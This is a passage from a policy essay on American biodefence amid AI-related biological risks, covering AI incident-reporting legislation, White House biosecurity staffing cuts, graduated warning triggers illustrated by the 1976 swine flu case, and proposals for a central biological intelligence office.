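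The November elections improved the prospects for a law, but not enough to make one likely. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted for an AI bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a presidential veto. He thinks mandatory incident reporting is among the few measures that might get that much support. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want developers to be required to test models before release and monitor misuse afterwards. A reporting duty would suit biological warnings well because it would give officials some of the results.

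### The people who would take the call

In 2023 the Situation Room had someone to call about a biological threat, but the *Washington Post* reported in August 2026 that this had not always been true since. The article, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, drew on four former officials who spoke anonymously. By the end of the Biden administration, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. After President Trump returned to office the team shrank rapidly, and at times nobody there worked exclusively on biosecurity. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-time worker from RAND.

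The administration removed all the staff from the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. It also closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and broke up the parts of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats.

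Officials have since started to rebuild. OpenAI has briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and the White House was reportedly starting an initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. A White House official told the newspaper that the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing" and that it was strengthening a Biden-era DNA policy, which the official described as technically limited despite the number of people who had worked on it. The official did not address the questions about staffing.

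The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) argues that a reorganisation should not immediately count as evidence of lower preparedness. Administrations have divided this work in different ways since the influenza pandemic of 1918. Moving pandemic planning into the National Security Council, where other biodefence staff already worked, may even have helped, because a separate office had kept the two apart. This is a fair answer to complaints about closed offices but not to the complaint about missing people, and the Atlantic Council itself calls the staff cuts a cause for concern. It recommends adding staff, updating the biodefence strategy and putting the national security adviser in charge.

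Some of the critics helped run the system that Trump dismantled, so they have reasons to think well of it. The delay to the DNA policy is evidence independent of their opinion. Trump set a deadline of August 2025 for a revised version, and it appeared about 15 months late. Staff shortages may not be the only cause, but ordering a specific action by a specific date was evidently not enough to get the policy revised on time.

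### The case for fixed triggers

A trigger mainly saves the time that officials would otherwise spend arguing:

time until people are protected = time to notice + time to decide + time to act

How much a trigger helps depends on the other two terms. The DNA screening system in the previous section takes 18 months to build. If officials would otherwise argue for three months about whether to build it, a trigger would cut the total from 21 months to 18. In an outbreak, officials can order treatments in days, so three weeks of argument might be most of the delay. A trigger for a slow safeguard therefore has to be based on an early sign, even if that means more false alarms.

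Deciding in advance also protects officials from pressure to do too little or too much. A company with a product to sell or a minister facing an election may want to play down a worrying result, while officials who fear blame may escalate everything.

People can game a trigger. If a score of 70% would delay a release, a developer has an incentive to stop at 69%, choose a more convenient test or reword the threshold. Governments can make this harder by using questions that developers have never seen, as Scale has tried to do with DualChem, and by having someone with no stake in the result do the measuring. Panjabi's physical signs are also harder to manipulate than a score. Incident reports remain vulnerable, because the company that knows about a problem is often the one that would suffer from reporting it. People may also have an incentive to exaggerate a danger. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues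 propose a trust fund for biological early warning that would release emergency money automatically, and an agency might overstate a threat to get the money.

A list of triggers can also miss threats that planners did not imagine, just as SARS surprised those who were expecting influenza. Two of Panjabi's signs concern people with little expertise, so they would not reveal a state programme staffed by experienced scientists. Triggers set only a minimum, and officials remain free to act on anything else that alarms them, but an official who would rather do nothing can point out that no trigger has appeared. It would therefore help to give a few senior people the power to demand a review without one. According to Axios, RAND's nine proposed measures follow a similar logic and are meant to reinforce each other because no single measure will stop every attacker.

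The hardest objection to answer is that a trigger can commit a government to the wrong act. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and the American government decided to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme. No pandemic followed, and the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness in some people. Officials had made a single decision to produce the vaccine and give it to everyone, although they could have produced it and waited for evidence that the virus was spreading before using it.

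The case also offers some support for triggers, since a second one between manufacture and vaccination might have prevented the mistake. It suggests matching each action to the strength of the warning sign. An ambiguous sign would only require someone to investigate and brief a named official. Stronger evidence would start work that is slow but easy to cancel, and only confirmation would start anything costly or irreversible. The named official could override the rule but would have to give reasons in writing. This exception weakens the commitment, and a determined government could use it every time, but there would at least be a record of who had decided to wait.

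### One office for biological warnings

Graduated triggers need someone to collect the warning signs. A working group at CSIS wants the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to restore its biological unit. Under the plan in *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs, 2026), the unit would analyse and share intelligence on biological threats, watch for foreign weapons programmes and speed up yearly assessments of how AI and biotechnology are changing the risk. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would combine the outbreak data that several civilian and military bodies now hold separately. Friedrichs, who led the White House pandemic office under Biden, is also one of the critics in the *Post*'s report, so the two sources are not independent. However, the working group included senior figures from both parties.

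Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for a centre covering AI threats more broadly. A general centre might be better able to spot a group using AI for both hacking and biology. A specialised one would be more likely to employ people who can tell a worrying experiment from an ordinary one. Making that distinction was the difficulty in most of the cases Anthropic disclosed.

Either kind of office would learn what AI companies and DNA suppliers know only if they had to report it or chose to. If the government relies on a single office, that office's errors can also mislead everyone who has to act. Before the 1973 war, Israel's leaders relied heavily on military intelligence's assessment, and the inquiry afterward recommended that other bodies make independent assessments. An American office would also need others to assess the same evidence independently, such as analysts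 at the health department.

The working group pairs its intelligence unit with a White House office that would have authority to bring together the biodefence agencies' budgets. One practical reason for wanting both is that the president's 2026 budget request proposed cutting biodefence funding by more than 11%, from about $30.3 billion. With only the intelligence unit, the government might get better warnings but have nobody able to pay for a response.
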